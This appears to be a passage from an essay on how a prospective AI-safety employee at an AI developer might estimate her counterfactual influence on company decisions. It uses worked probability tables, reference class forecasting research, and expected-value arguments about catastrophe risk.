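She then halves the figure because she is junior and won't attend the meetings where executives decide. She would have cut it to a quarter, but the executives will see her test results. She halves it again because the runner-up might have made the same objections and won.

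| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one objection changes a decision | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Objections she actually makes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that at least one works, if they are independent | 2% | 10% | 34% |
| After adjusting for seniority and role | 1% | 5% | 34% |
| After adjusting for the runner-up | 0.5% | 2.5% | 17% |

The high column makes no deduction for seniority, because it assumes that executives rely heavily on her tests.

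Next she decides how much weight to give her original estimate of 30%. She thinks that if she met two new safety recruits, she could tell 60% of the time which of them would have more influence. That gives an accuracy of 0.2, and a corrected estimate of 2.5 + 0.2 × (30 − 2.5), or 8%.

Even 8% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that recruits' estimates are right on average. If most recruits would also say 30%, her answer doesn't distinguish her from them, and her estimate should be the class figure of 2.5%. She could check by asking a few of them for their estimates.

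Her full range runs from 0.5% to about 20%. The upper figure comes from the high column, with a fifth of the gap between 17% and 30% added. She keeps the range this wide, though it may look too wide because her assumptions are unlikely to be all too low or all too high together. Her reason is that Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time.

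Her ordinary work may also add to the danger. Suppose her tools help the company reach dangerous capabilities one day sooner than it would have with the runner-up. She assumes that a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, so the lost day raises it by about 27 in a million. She also assumes that changing one important decision would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, or 1,000 in a million.

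| Chance that she changes a decision | Risk removed, per million | Risk added, per million | Net reduction, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (first guess) | 300 | 27 | 273 |
| 20% | 200 | 27 | 173 |
| 8% | 80 | 27 | 53 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 27 | −2 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 27 | −22 |

With her first guess, she hardly needed to think about the harm. At 2.5%, the harm and the benefit are about equal, so whether the job reduces risk depends on how dangerous one day of faster progress is, which nobody knows. If a year's delay would lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the job would reduce risk in every row.

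The table leaves out the value of the tests themselves. If her tests lower the risk by 50 in a million more than the runner-up's would, she should prefer taking the job to leaving it to the runner-up, even if she has almost no influence on decisions.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

Comparison with past cases has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from construction. In 2003, Britain began requiring planners of large public projects to base their forecasts on how similar projects had turned out, a method called reference class forecasting. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) studied 107 major projects and found that the average British cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British projects beat their target for finishing within budget by 12%, while projects in the United States, which had not adopted the method, fell 17% short.

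Some of this improvement is probably automatic, because a budget that includes a margin for overruns is harder to exceed. The earlier British figure also came from a government review, because the original records no longer existed. But Park tested real cost forecasts, whereas most earlier researchers had only calculated how well the method would have done on finished projects.

*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles and finds that reference class forecasting usually predicted costs better than conventional methods. An exception was a study of transport projects in Iceland, where the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* presents a public signaling program as a case in which the method was inaccurate. Researchers still disagree about whether cost overruns come mainly from optimism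 or from honest mistakes about complicated projects.

A correction that works in one field may not work in another. Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012), in *Planning for the planning fallacy*, examined two datasets covering about 4,000 projects. Almost every project in one dataset went over budget, but the other showed little or no planning fallacy. They note that a correction for single-span bridges won't help with double-span ones. The nuclear regulator differs from an AI developer much more than those bridges differ from each other.

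They also warn that people can game a correction they know about. A contractor who expects officials to add 25% to his estimate can bid 20% too low. A recruit could likewise game her own correction by starting with a higher guess because she knows she will reduce it later. This is a good reason to write down the first guess before working out the correction.

Builders have thousands of finished projects with recorded costs, but nobody has a comparable record of employees' influence. Kahneman and Tversky said that their procedure had not been systematically evaluated.

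Some evidence supports asking outsiders for an estimate. In Buehler and colleagues' computer tutorial experiment, the students were too optimistic and the observers too pessimistic, and the midpoint of their average forecasts was 0.2 days off. But this is one experiment on a short task, and outsiders can also be badly wrong, as the psychiatrists were when they predicted how Milgram's participants would behave. A recruit should ask several people, including someone who has worked at the company. She should not tell them her own estimate first, because people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they start from.

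Writing down predictions and checking them on a fixed date has weaker support. Kahneman and Tversky credit constant repetition and feedback for the success of weather forecasters, whose ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as the forecasters said they would. But an employee may get only two results in three years. Even frequent feedback isn't always enough, as it didn't steadily improve the estimates of the students in Moore and Healy's study. A written record would at least keep her from misremembering what she expected.

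She also can't learn much by waiting to see whether she changes a decision. Suppose she thinks her chance of changing one over three years is equally likely to be 30% or 2.5%. If three years pass and she hasn't changed one, the probability that 30% was right falls only from 50% to 42%. She would learn more by predicting things that happen more often, such as whether she will hear about launches before executives have fixed the date, and whether they will answer her memos.

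No one seems to have directly tested setting resignation conditions in advance. The closest parallel may be Anthropic, which said beforehand what would make it pause and dropped the commitment in 2026, partly because its thresholds had proved ambiguous. A promise to leave "if the company becomes reckless" would be similarly ambiguous. The recruit could instead promise to resign if the company releases a model that its current written policy forbids. She could also promise to start looking for another job if, after 18 months, she has never heard about a major launch before the company decided on it.

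She could give a copy to a friend outside the company who will ask about it on the agreed date. She may still have good reasons to change a condition, but she should explain them to the friend before that date.

### Whether a lower estimate changes the decision

A corrected estimate matters most to someone who is joining an organization mainly to influence it. If she is joining because she can do better research there, it makes little difference whether her chance of changing an important decision is 30% or 3%.

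She should correct her estimates for other jobs as well. Halving every estimate wouldn't change their order, but noisier estimates should be reduced more, and that can change the order. Suppose she scores a developer job at 4 and a job at an outside testing group at 2, on a scale where such jobs average 0 and their true values have a variance of 1. If the errors have a variance of 9 for the developer job and 1 for the testing job, the corrected scores are 0.4 and 1, which makes the testing job the better choice.

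Some people argue for joining on the grounds that good safety researchers outside the companies compete for scarce funding. If a recruit declines an offer, the job may go to someone who cares less about safety, and the recruit may take a grant that would otherwise have gone to an equally good researcher. Her refusal would then make the company worse without improving outside research. This argument is sound where funding is scarce, but not where outside groups have money and can't find enough good people.

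A lower estimate may also lead her to a different job at the same company, such as helping to write the rules for releasing models.

### Raising the odds from 20% to 20.01%

Some people who favor joining reply that even a tiny influence is enough to justify it. They suggest that AI developers have perhaps a 20% chance of building aligned superintelligence, and that raising it to 20.01% would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. If failure would kill all 8 billion people, that increase would save 800,000 lives on average.

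One chance in 10,000 is worth taking seriously when so many lives are at stake, but this is as true of doing harm as of doing good. An engineer who lowers the odds from 20% to 19.99%, by leaving outside researchers less time to solve alignment, causes 800,000 deaths on average. A job outside the companies might also raise the odds by a hundredth of a percentage point, and then the argument is no reason to prefer a job at the developer.

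Nobody can measure effects this small, so it is hard to know even whether they are good or bad. Suppose a recruit estimates that her net effect would be +0.01 points, with a standard error of 0.05. On that evidence alone, the chance that she would do more good than harm is only about 58%.

She can correct this figure too. If employees' true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01, she should keep only 1/26 of her estimate, or about 0.0004 points. Taking the job would still save about 30,000 lives on average. But if the average employee lowers the odds by 0.001 points, her corrected estimate is about −0.0006, and taking the job would cause about 46,000 deaths on average.

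So the answer depends less on her own calculation than on whether the average employee does good or harm. Carlsmith starts from the premise that an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing. Anyone who accepts this has to judge whether the company is good for the world, and can't avoid that judgment by multiplying a small probability by a very large number.

### If the realistic people leave

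Giving employees better estimates of their influence risks driving out the realistic employees and leaving the overconfident ones. In the bell-curve example, if all the joiners halved their estimates and left when the result fell below 1, two-thirds of them would leave, and those who stayed would be more influential and more realistic. But if only half of the joiners made the correction and nobody replaced those who left, the people who never corrected their estimates would rise from half of the group to three-quarters.

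In this example, the remaining staff would have slightly more influence on average than before (1.02 instead of 0.92), but more of them would be wrong about how much they have. The real effect could be worse if the people who correct their estimates are also better at judging whether a model is dangerous.

An employee deciding alone whether to leave has already accounted for part of the damage her departure would do, because counterfactual influence compares her with her replacement. But if many people leave at once, the company may run out of good replacements, and each departure then does more damage than it would have done alone. People considering leaving together should therefore estimate their effect as a group.

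An employee who worries that only worse people would remain if she left could use that argument to stay whatever the company did, as the members Hirschman described did when they felt they had to prevent the worst. The worry is therefore not a reason for every realistic person to stay. But a realistic estimate of her influence doesn't always mean she should leave, since she may have good research to do there.

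### Whether optimism helps people succeed

Someone might also object that accurate estimates discourage people. If confidence improves performance, a person who overrates her chances may achieve more than one who estimates them accurately. An employee who expects to fail may not ask, and people underestimate how often others will say yes to a direct request.

But this is a reason to be confident when making the case, not when deciding whether to take the job. If a hesitant objection has a 5% chance of working and a confident one has 8%, a recruit who expects to speak confidently should use 8% in her estimate. Using 30% would not help her, and could lead her to take a job that does more harm than good or to stay in it too long.

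In their article for executives, Lovallo and Kahneman recommended a similar division of labor, in which the people who make decisions are realistic and those who carry them out are optimistic. A company can give these tasks to different people, but a recruit has to do both herself. She could, for example, estimate her influence before accepting the offer and revisit the estimate only on review dates she has set.
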